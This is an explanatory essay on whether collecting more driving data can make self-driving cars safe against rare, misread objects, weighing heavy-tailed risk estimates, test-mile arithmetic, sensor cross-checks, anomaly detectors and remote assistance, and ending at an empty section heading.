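There is good evidence that driving models improve with more data, but at a diminishing rate. Researchers often describe the improvement with a power law. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, write a model's average prediction error, or loss, as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

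where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training examples and $E$ the error that remains however large both become. With an invented $\beta$ of 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term, and halving it again would take a hundred times as much. This is a strong reason to look for informative examples instead of recording more ordinary driving.

Baniodeh and colleagues, who work at Waymo, trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. For a training budget of $C$ computing operations, they estimated the best model size and number of examples as

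$$N_{opt} \propto C^{0.63 \pm 0.08}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}.$$

With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and use about 2.8 times as many examples. These figures show how to divide a computing budget and don't measure how fast errors fall. For the same computing budget, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because uncommon kinds of driving take many examples to learn.

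Larger budgets also led to fewer failures in simulated driving, where a failure meant a collision or progress much faster or slower than the human driver's. But the budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures. A power law fitted the loss better with a constant added, which suggests that the loss has a floor. That floor could reflect real unpredictability in traffic, or only the limits of the data and of the information the models received.

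The models received the state of each traffic light, with a confidence value, from a separate perception system and did not process camera images themselves. If that system had reported a balloon as a green light, the models would have received it as a green light. The results therefore support collecting more data for planning, but the study did not test whether more data improves detection.

Baniodeh and colleagues also summarise work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who did train end-to-end models, using 30,000 hours of driving. Performance followed a power law in the amount of data, and increasing the share of rare scenarios improved it significantly further. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds similar curves for most types of manoeuvre. Reversing was an exception because it was so rare in the test that the results varied widely. Even so, after training on 5,000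 scenes, the model had no collisions when reversing. A smooth average curve may therefore be a poor guide to performance in any particular rare case.

*World Engine* compares training on more ordinary driving scenes with adding simulated rare ones. As its developers increased the training data from 12,000 to 103,000 scenes, the gains in rare cases levelled off. A model trained on 50,000 scenes and then on simulated rare ones did better than a model trained on more than twice as many ordinary scenes. The developers estimate that matching the first model's success rate with ordinary data alone would take about ten times as much data, or roughly 500,000 scenes, which is far beyond the range they tested. Their method can only produce more examples of the kinds of failure that appear in the recorded drives, so it can't cover a kind of dangerous situation that no car in the fleet has recorded.

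## The case that rare objects cannot all be covered

How much safer a fleet can become by collecting rare cases depends on how many dangerous situations it has yet to encounter. Koopman has argued since 2018 that too many will remain. In a position paper, "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", and a blog post summarising it, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he criticises the "drive/fail/fix" process, in which engineers drive the car until it makes a mistake, correct the mistake and carry on driving.

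Koopman's main premise is that events on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they are frequent. He also assumes that a car is likely to mishandle a kind of event missing from its training data, and that teaching it to handle one kind does little to help it with the others. If all this is true, each fix removes only a tiny part of the risk, and progress stalls before the car is safe enough.

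In his 2026 essay, Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery by buying a million Powerball tickets. The tickets would show the small prizes well but would probably include no jackpot, the outcome that matters most. He estimates that the risk of dying in a crash during one mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the jackpot with three tickets.

### Two tails with the same failure rate

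*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two hypothetical cars that each meet one unsafe "surprise" per million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix every surprise they find.

The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each should turn up about ten times during the test. The chance of missing any particular one is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly find them all and, with luck, fix them.

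The second car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all are different. The engineers fix about 1,000 kinds, ten times as many as for the first car, and 99,000 remain. The car now meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Halving its original failure rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

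The numbers are invented, and real surprises are not all equally rare. The example shows that a developer can't predict how much fixes will help from the failure rate at the start of testing. Koopman's slides leave open which car is more realistic, since the title of the slide on the heavy tail in the real world has a question mark.

### Estimating the unseen share

A developer can estimate how much a log has missed without knowing everything that exists. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). It estimates the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared, which is also the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind. If $K_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ events, the Good-Turing estimate is

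$$\hat{U} = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a car has logged 200 unusual objects on the road: 90 plastic bags, 50 cardboard boxes, 30 pieces of tyre, 20 fallen cones, 2 ladders and 8 things that each appeared once, such as a sofa and a kite. Dividing the 8 objects seen once by the total of 200 gives an estimate that about 4% of the unusual objects the car meets next will be of a kind not in the log.

The single sightings matter because they show how often an object in the log would have been new, judged against the other 199. The sofa would have been new because none of the others is a sofa, while a plastic bag would not, because the log contains at least one more. Checking every object this way gives 8 out of 200 that would have been new.

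How fast the unseen share shrinks depends on the tail. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value after $n$ independent events as

$$E[U_n] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of kind $k$. Each term is the chance that the next event is of kind $k$ multiplied by the chance that none of the first $n$ was.

Now suppose that the frequency of the $k$-th most common kind falls as a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1. After $n$ events, the log will contain most kinds with an expected count above one, which means those up to a rank of roughly $n^{1/s}$. Adding up the probabilities of all the rarer kinds gives an unseen share of about

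$$U_n \propto n^{-(1-1/s)}.$$

A smaller $s$ means a heavier tail and slower progress.

| Exponent $s$ | Reduction in unseen share from ten times the data | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6-fold | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.2-fold | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | 1.5-fold | 1,000,000 times as much |

A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, uses self-driving cars as an example and concludes that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". This is too strong as a general rule. With $s = 2$, a fleet a hundred times larger could cut its unseen share tenfold in the time it took to collect the original log. With $s = 1.2$, it would cut that share only about twofold, and the post's conclusion would be right for practical purposes.

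*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share, including Good-Turing, is reliable for every possible distribution. For power laws, however, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that the Good-Turing estimate converges on the true value at close to the best possible rate.

### Combinations and a changing world

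Common objects can form rare combinations, such as a green balloon on an overhead wire beside a red light. If 1,000 familiar things can appear at an intersection, they can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If three of these things each appear at one intersection in a hundred, independently of one another, all three appear together at only one in a million. A data set could therefore contain thousands of examples of each thing but none of all three together.

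Most combinations make no difference to driving, but some, like a worker holding a stop sign, change what the car should do. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, then realised the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. A car could have detected both the person and the dog and still driven into the leash between them.

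Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe a related problem called the curse of dimensionality. Approximating a function of $d$ variables within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ samples if we know only that the function never changes too steeply. For an error of 0.1, that is about a thousand samples with three variables and ten billion with ten. This is a worst case, and real scenes have regularities that a network can use. Liu and Feng point out that deep learning has succeeded in problems with huge numbers of possible states, such as the game of Go.

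New kinds of rare objects also keep appearing. For example, a Tesla displayed LED street lamps that had turned purple as green lights, and data collected before lamps began to turn purple could not have included them. Koopman lists local customs and events that a car's software may not account for, such as chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces, road closures for foot races, and the first day of school. Some of these have existed for decades but are new to a fleet that has just arrived in the city.

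The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the log. A low estimate from Phoenix is therefore weak evidence about Pittsburgh, or about Phoenix in five years. If new kinds of object keep appearing, the share of events involving unseen kinds cannot fall to zero, however large the old log is. It levels off at a point that depends on how quickly the fleet finds and learns new kinds compared with how quickly they appear.

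### The curse of rarity

A network may not learn from a rare event even if the event is recorded. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this is the real difficulty, whether or not the distribution has a long tail.

At each training step, a network averages over a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters. If only one example in a million carries useful information about a dangerous event, a batch of 1,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Nearly every step therefore adds noise from ordinary driving but no information about the danger.

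Liu and Feng express this as a theorem. Let $P(B)$ be the share of the data that comes from the rare, critical events $B$, and define their rarity as $r = -\log_{10}P(B)$. The theorem compares the gradient estimated from all the data, $\tilde{\mu}$, with one that counts only the critical events, $\hat{\mu}$. Both have the same average, but their variances satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \geq 10^{r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}).$$

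For events that make up a millionth of the data, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance.

The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold approximately, particularly early in training, and say that neither needs to hold exactly in practice. They report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas those in driving often exceed a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous events to learn from.

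However, Liu and Feng dismiss the shape of the tail too readily. Koopman's two cars have the same overall failure rate and differ only in how it is spread over kinds, yet testing makes one almost perfect and hardly improves the other. The shape determines how many kinds a fleet will find, while Liu and Feng's theorem is about how hard it is to learn from a kind once the fleet has found it.

The theorem also partly supports collecting rare examples. Training only on the critical events removes the extra variance, and Liu and Feng list better use of such data as one of three remedies. But developers must first identify those events, which is hard when the detector makes errors with high confidence.

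Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, combine the two problems. In many common scenes, a driver could reasonably do several things, but the recording shows only one of them, so these scenes add random noise to training. Over $T$ training steps, the useful signal about a kind with probability $p$ grows as $pT$, while the noise grows as $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. The signal exceeds the noise only when

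$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

A kind that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training data. With a power-law tail, the share of events the network has not learned shrinks as $T^{-(s-1)/(2s)}$, with half the exponent of the unseen share. At $s = 2$, cutting the unlearned share tenfold would take 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the unseen share.

This derivation uses a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which promotes Meteor as a way round the problem, so they have an interest in showing that plain scaling is slow. The result also fits planning better than detection, because several manoeuvres may be correct in one scene, but there is only one correct answer to whether a balloon is a traffic light.

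### What test miles can settle

A developer might measure deaths per mile instead of counting the kinds of object covered in training. If the car causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do, it may not matter how many objects are missing from its training data. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate a lower death rate.

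Let $R$ be the probability that a car completes a mile without a failure. If it drives $n$ miles with no failures at all, the confidence $C$ that it is at least that reliable is $1-R^n$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Any death during the test, or a demand for more precision, would increase the required mileage.

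| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. It would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Fleets are now much larger. At the same pace, 4,000 cars would take about four months to drive the shorter distance and about 13 years to drive the longer one.

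Larger fleets have therefore made some of these tests feasible, but they don't make testing an easy way to settle the matter before release. Cars in commercial service collect the miles while they carry passengers, so the public bears the risk that the test is meant to measure. Strictly, the miles are also evidence only about the software that drove them, and developers keep changing it. The human benchmark changes too. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and has since fallen.

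A good overall rate also doesn't show which objects the car would misread. Koopman's second car could drive for years without encountering most of its remaining surprises. Closed tracks and simulation are safer places to look for them, but Koopman warns in his slides that each "only tests things you have thought of".

### Whether unseen kinds are dangerous

Supporters of collecting more data can reply that most unfamiliar objects don't lead to dangerous mistakes. For example, a car that has never encountered a kite can drive past one lying on the verge. Their reply is a fair criticism of using the Good-Turing estimate to measure risk. In the invented log, 4% of unusual objects would be new, but perhaps only one in a thousand of those would make the car do something dangerous.

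The reply is weaker against Koopman's numerical example, which counts only surprises that are already unsafe. It also affects how high the risk is more than how quickly the risk falls with more data. If a constant fraction of unseen kinds of object is dangerous, the danger falls at the same slow rate as the unseen share.

Koopman counts a potentially severe event as a safety problem even if nobody gets hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". At one unsafe surprise per million miles, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would meet about 200 a year. A car that enters an empty intersection after wrongly detecting a green light does no damage, but it would make the same mistake with traffic crossing.

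### Whether a car must see every kind

Another reply is that models generalise from the kinds of object they have seen to those they haven't. This contradicts Koopman's assumptions that a car mishandles whatever is missing from its training data and that fixing one kind does little for others. If examples of balloons and shop signs also teach a detector to reject paper lanterns, then all three are one kind for that detector, and the tail is lighter than it appears when each object is counted separately.

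Liu and Feng propose better generalisation as one remedy. They point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. This comparison is weakened by the years a learner driver has already spent recognising objects and predicting how people move. Liu and Feng also consider large language and vision-language models promising, though such models can invent things that aren't there. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some combinations but not to be enough. He also doubts that retraining always fixes even the case it targets, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses.

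Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, attack the premise that the kinds are too many to list. They call the tail "huge, but it is enumerable" with tools that can name whole classes of failure. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data. They propose to minimise the error in the worst class instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{S} E_{(x,y)\sim G(S)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right].$$

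Here $S$ is a named scenario, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and $G(S)$ produces variations of it. The function $\ell$ measures the error of the model $f_\theta$ on an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$. If the model does badly on a rare class, that class gets as much attention as a common one.

This could greatly reduce the number of separate problems. One example is a model that overlooks people whose legs or heads are hidden, and fixing that would cover bulky coats, car bonnets and many other obstructions. But Meteor starts from failures in Mobileye's training data. A class missing from that data can enter the list only if it resembles one that has already caused an error, so the claim that the tail can be enumerated assumes much of what Koopman disputes.

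### How much remaining risk to accept

The last reply is that the tail is heavy, but a safe car doesn't have to cover all of it. Human drivers also encounter things they have never seen, and society still lets them drive. Koopman agrees, and says the question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

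The reply therefore rejects full coverage as a goal but doesn't refute Koopman's premises. The arithmetic also still applies, because the amount of data needed to reach a tolerable level depends on how heavy the tail is. To cut its unseen share tenfold, a fleet would need 100 times as much data at $s = 2$, but a million times as much at $s = 1.2$, which no fleet could collect.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe how a developer might justify the remaining risk by monitoring near misses closely and responding to each before a similar case causes a serious loss. They warn that this argument must account for edge cases that occur together. A storm or a power cut can present the same unfamiliar situation to many cars in one night, before anyone has time to fix the first error.

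Critics also dispute what risk is tolerable. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add other criteria, including that the cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. A fleet could reduce total deaths and still fail these tests if it regularly misjudged road workers in yellow clothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly argue that a car could fail every time it met a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and still have a good average, because such cases are so rare.

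### The missing measurement

Much of this dispute depends on the exponent $s$, but neither Koopman nor Liu and Feng measured it for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use $s = 1.25$ as an example because it gives a rate of improvement close to the one they report for large language models, which is not evidence about driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a type of power law to real driving data, including recordings from Waymo cars, but that law describes how drivers and automated cars behave, not how often each kind of object appears.

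A company with a large fleet could estimate $s$ for unusual objects by sorting a random sample of encounters into kinds, calculating the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share, and repeating this with a sample ten times as large. If the unseen share fell from 4% to about 1.3%, $s$ would be near 2, whereas a fall to only about 2.7% would put $s$ near 1.2.

How well a company's log covers rare objects depends on how finely the company sorts them. If "balloon" is one kind, a few hundred sightings may cover it, but if "green balloon at signal height beside a red light" is its own kind, the log may not contain one. The useful categories group objects that the network handles alike, and these groupings can change every time engineers retrain it.

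## The case for cross-checks and remote help

Supporters of the third position reason that if some unusual objects will always be missing from a fleet's training data, a car has to stay safe when it misreads one. They design the car to act on a label only when other evidence agrees, and let it stop and ask a person when the evidence conflicts. A detector may still label a balloon as a green light, but that label alone should not be enough to send the car into an intersection.

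### Google's rule for traffic lights

In 2011, when Google was developing its early self-driving cars, Fairfield and Urmson described software that uses a prior map to predict the region of the camera image where each traffic light should appear. The car goes only if it detects at least one green light and no red or yellow ones.

The windows exclude most lookalikes. The software would ignore the moon, a flag at a service station or a balloon outside a car dealership unless the object lined up with a mapped light. But Wu and colleagues explain that designers usually enlarge the windows to allow for errors in the map, the camera's calibration and the car's estimate of its own position. If the camera's recorded direction is off by one degree, a light 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its predicted place. A window large enough to allow for this would also include a balloon tied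 to the wire beside the light.

The second half of the rule protects against that balloon. In an invented example, a car faces three red lights, misses each of them 5% of the time, and reports a false green in 0.1% of approaches. It goes wrongly only if it reports the false green and also misses all three reds. If these errors are independent, the probability is

$$0.05^3 \times 0.001 = 1.25 \times 10^{-7},$$

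or 1 in 8 million. A car that went whenever it detected any green light would be wrong once in 1,000 approaches.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. A low sun behind the signals, a dirty lens or a tall lorry can hide all three lights at once. If there is a 1% chance of that, the probability becomes

$$0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 1.25 \times 10^{-7} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 80 times worse. For a fleet of 4,000 cars that each approach 100 red lights a day, the difference is between one wrong decision every 20 days and four a day. Better detection of individual lights would hardly help. Halving the 5% would lower the total by only about 1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

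A balloon directly in front of a light is worse still, because it causes both errors. It hides the red lamp and puts a green patch where the map predicts a light. If the detector labels the patch green, the car depends on detecting the other two red lights. It would miss both about once in 400 approaches if the misses were independent, and about once in 80 with the 1% shared cause. If only one signal faces the lane, the car has no other red light to detect, and the map check supports the wrong label.

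The rule also makes the car stop more often than necessary. If the car has a 1% chance of mistaking each green light for red or yellow, it will stop needlessly at about 3% of intersections with three green lights. A signal without power never shows green, so a car following only this rule would wait there indefinitely. Designers therefore need a separate procedure for dark signals, and Waymo's came under strain in San Francisco in December 2025.

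### Combining two sensors

A second kind of sensor can check the camera's detection of obstacles. How much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of real obstacles and report a false obstacle in one scene out of 1,000, and their errors are independent. The table uses these invented rates to compare two simple rules for handling disagreement.

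| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 scenes |
| Brake only if both report it | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 scenes |

The first rule prevents more collisions but doubles needless stops. The second nearly eliminates needless stops but misses twice as many obstacles as one sensor alone. A designer who worries about hitting pedestrians will choose something close to the first rule, so the car will brake for things that only one sensor reports.

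Researchers who developed GhostBusters, a 2020 system for checking what a camera detects, ran a test that seems to show this. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X toward it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car slowed to 14 mph, even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and a projection has no depth. In a second test, they inserted a stop sign for half a second into an advertisement on a 42-inch screen in the road. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. This was a deliberate version of Weedman's billboard, with a sign that a human driver could easily overlook.

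The developers argue that such cars rely on the camera because ignoring it could mean missing a real pedestrian. That fits the first rule in the table, although the test can't show how Tesla's software combined its sensors.

The same trade-off lies behind the dispute over camera-only cars. Tesla's driving system uses cameras and no longer relies on radar, while Waymo's combines cameras with lidar and radar. Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive by sight. They also argue that when a second sensor disagrees with the camera, the software has to choose between them and may choose wrongly. Opponents answer that lidar measures distance without having to identify the object first, so it can detect a solid obstacle that the camera system has mislabelled or missed.

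The opponents have the better argument about obstacles, since a disagreement between sensors at least gives the car a reason to slow down while it gathers more evidence. But the Model X test suggests that extra sensors help only if the software uses them to check the camera's readings. The dispute matters much less for the colour of a traffic light, because both companies' cars have to detect it with a camera.

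### Checking depth, surface and surroundings

GhostBusters avoids the need for a second sensor by checking the camera image in several ways. When a detector finds a road sign, the system cuts it out of the image and passes it to four small networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network checks whether the sign has a realistic surface, since a projection onto a wall may show bricks through the picture.
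- The light network checks the brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses the way points in the image move as the car drives, which differs between near and distant things.

A fifth network combines the findings of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. Dividing the work matters because a single network could rely on brightness alone, which would be another shortcut. The developers trained a single network for comparison. With the threshold set so that neither system rejected any real sign in the test, the single network recognised 97.6% of the fake signs and the five-network committee recognised 99.4%. At least two of the four networks disagreed on 90% of the images, so they were using different evidence. The check took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is fast enough for a moving car.

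These are good results for projected signs, but they came from narrow data. The developers collected images of real signs by driving through city streets at night, and made the fakes by projecting signs onto nine surfaces. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, so the test fakes were probably on the same surfaces as the training fakes. The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passed 100 signs a day might reject a real one about every 17 days.

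The context network could catch an error like mistaking the stop sign on Weedman's billboard for a real one, because the sign is surrounded by an advertisement. The depth network would be less useful, since a real stop sign is as flat as a printed one.

The balloon would be harder. It is a solid object, and above an intersection it hangs where a traffic light would be. The light network might distinguish it from a lit lamp in daylight, because the balloon only reflects light, but GhostBusters was built for signs and would need new training. Checking the balloon's distance is also difficult. Wu and colleagues note that estimating depth from one image works badly against the sky, and that two-camera systems become unreliable at long range, where the object covers only a few pixels. Traffic lights usually appear under these conditions.

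### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of check tests whether the object resembles anything in the training data. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) distinguish online detection, which runs while the car drives, from offline detection, in which engineers search recordings and simulations, in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. Offline detection feeds the collection loop described earlier, but only online detection can stop the car from acting on a misreading as it happens.

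The simplest method is a threshold on the detector's own confidence, but the balloon from the earlier example would pass it.

A second method measures distance in the network's features, the numbers it computes before it assigns a label. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_k$ of the training examples for each label $k$, and the typical spread of the examples around those averages, $\Sigma$. For a new object with features $f(x)$, the software computes

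$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

This is the distance to the nearest label, with differences counting for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot. An object far from every label gets a large distance even if one label fits much better than the others, so the method keeps information that softmax discards. But it can only use features the network has learned. If those features mainly record that something is round, bright and green, the balloon will be close to the average green light.

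A third method trains a network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary roads. The network hasn't been trained on images of a sofa in the road, so it should rebuild one badly, and the difference between the original and rebuilt images reveals the object. But a network trained on thousands of green lights can easily rebuild a round green patch. Like the confidence threshold, both methods are therefore better suited to detecting strange debris than lookalikes.

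Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use a newer method in which the network gives each label an amount of evidence, $\alpha_i$, instead of only a probability. With $C$ labels, the uncertainty due to unfamiliarity is

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\alpha_i}.$$

For example, evidence of 12, 4, 2 and 2 for four labels gives the first label 60% and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 6, 2, 1 and 1 gives the same 60% but doubles the uncertainty to 0.4, because the network has half as much evidence in total.

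All of these methods need a threshold, which determines how many false alarms they raise. Researchers who test them on road images often choose the threshold that catches 95% of the pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects, then report the share of ordinary pixels that the method also flags. If that share is 1%, the method wrongly flags about 20,000 pixels in an image of two million. These may be easy to filter out if they are scattered across the image, but they could look like an obstacle if they are grouped together.

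The rarity of the objects makes this worse. Suppose a method catches 95% of unfamiliar objects and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes, and that one scene in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar object. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Some of the real ones wouldn't matter either, because, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, an unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but causes the car no difficulty. A car that braked for every alarm would be undrivable, so the alarm has to trigger a milder response, such as slowing slightly or running a further check.

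### Reasoning from what other drivers do

Kimbrell and colleagues use the behaviour of other vehicles as a further check. If several cars cross an intersection from the side, the light facing the automated car is almost certainly red, whatever colour its camera detects. If several cars ahead change lanes at the same place with no intersection nearby, there is probably something in the road. The team wrote these inferences as a logic program, a set of explicit rules that a computer applies to facts about the scene.

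The logic program's facts come from neural networks. One produces a view of the scene from above, and another classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes. The software then looks for groups of at least two vehicles that did the same thing near the same place within 20 seconds. When the outputs of the logic program and the traffic-light detector differ, the system uses the logic program's answer and can report which rule produced it.

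The team tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one experiment, they added noise to the traffic-light detector and ran the rules only when the detector's uncertainty was high. In four simulated towns, the detector alone found 42% to 79% of the red lights, and adding the rules raised this to 77% to 99%. The rules also made a slightly larger share of the red-light reports correct in three towns. In the fourth, all of them were already correct.

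The results were more mixed when the rules ran all the time. The detector in that experiment was weak, finding only 5% to 41% of the red lights on its own and 21% to 99% with the rules. In one recording, though, nearly half of the combined system's reports of red were wrong, and each error could cause a needless stop. A strong detector would gain less from the rules and might lose more when they were mistaken.

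In a second experiment, closer to the problem of rare objects, the team put animals on the road that had not appeared in the training data. The detector found none of them. It was still right in 93% of frames in one town and 94% in the other, because most frames had no animal. The rules, triggered by the unfamiliarity measure, found 29% of the animals in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues blame the misses on the uncertainty estimates, which did not always trigger the rules. After rounding, the percentages match two in seven and one in three, which suggests that very few frames contained animals.

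Kimbrell and colleagues claim their work proves that 100% accurate perception is possible. The evidence doesn't support this. The system reached 100% in a test with stopped vehicles, but in those recordings other cars always changed lanes around the obstacle. The rules don't help on an empty road at night, where a car that misreads a red light as green could still drive through it as someone approaches from the side. Detecting a group of vehicles also takes time, so the team excluded the first frames after a light turned green when evaluating the rules.

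Even so, this kind of check has an advantage over the others in the balloon case. A balloon can fool the camera and match the map, but it doesn't change what cross traffic does. Those drivers see the signal from a different side, so their behavior is much less likely to reflect the detector's error.

A vision-language model could reason about the scene without a rule for each situation. The models that Bao and colleagues tested are too slow for a moving car, but a car already waiting at a stop line could use one to check whether the green object has a housing before moving. This check would still rely on the same camera image, so it would be weaker than checking the movement of real traffic.

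### Remote assistance

When the checks disagree and the car can't resolve the conflict, it can ask a person for help. Waymo (2026) said about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The staff must have driving licences and pass screening that includes an assessment for colour blindness. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo says they advise the car and "do not directly control, steer, or drive" it. Only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car remotely.

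Koopman disagrees that remote help is optional advice. If a car is unsure whether a light is red and a person answers, the answer may decide whether the car enters the intersection. He thinks robotaxis cannot currently operate in general traffic without such help, and he sees its widespread use as an admission that training has not covered the edge cases. Waymo's description and Koopman's are compatible, since a person can be responsible for a dangerous decision without steering the car.

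The first of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance is that the car has to detect when it needs help. This is the hardest condition to meet for misread objects, because a network that assigns high confidence to a wrong label won't trigger a request. A rule that compares a reported green light with the red lights beside it can trigger the request instead.

Second, the person has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call. A live view may not show the "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, or whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.

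The person also needs enough time and enough control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complicated scene could take tens of seconds. A car at 40 mph travels about 180 metres in ten seconds, so remote help is useful mainly after the car has slowed or stopped. Nobody could have answered a call in the few seconds before the Tempe crash. Help can be slow even for a stopped car. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* describes Zoox robotaxis that got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity and took about ten minutes to free, even with remote staff.

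Finally, the system has to limit the harm from the remote worker's mistakes. If the worker wrongly tells the car that a light is green, Koopman doesn't expect the car to discover the error in time. The worker would probably recognise a balloon that fooled the network, but the worker and the network both depend on the car's cameras, so glare may hide a lamp from both.

These four conditions are more useful as a list of things for a company to measure, such as how often its cars make errors without asking for help and how often its staff give wrong answers. They are too broad to help much in finding causes. Koopman writes that every incident in the news is in a sense a failure of one of them, but any mistake the car makes without calling for help counts as a failure of the first.

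Little of this is public. Senator Markey's office (2026) sent 14 questions about remote assistance to each of seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. The office's report argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup. Its press release (2026) describes the companies' safety practices as a patchwork.

The number of staff also limits how cautious the cars can be. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or one per car about every 21 minutes in a fleet of 3,000. A detector of unfamiliar objects that checked the scene once a second and raised a false alarm 1% of the time would produce 36 alarms per car per hour, almost 13 times what the staff could handle. A company can reduce false alarms, hire more people or, most cheaply, let the cars handle more cases without help.

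### The San Francisco blackout

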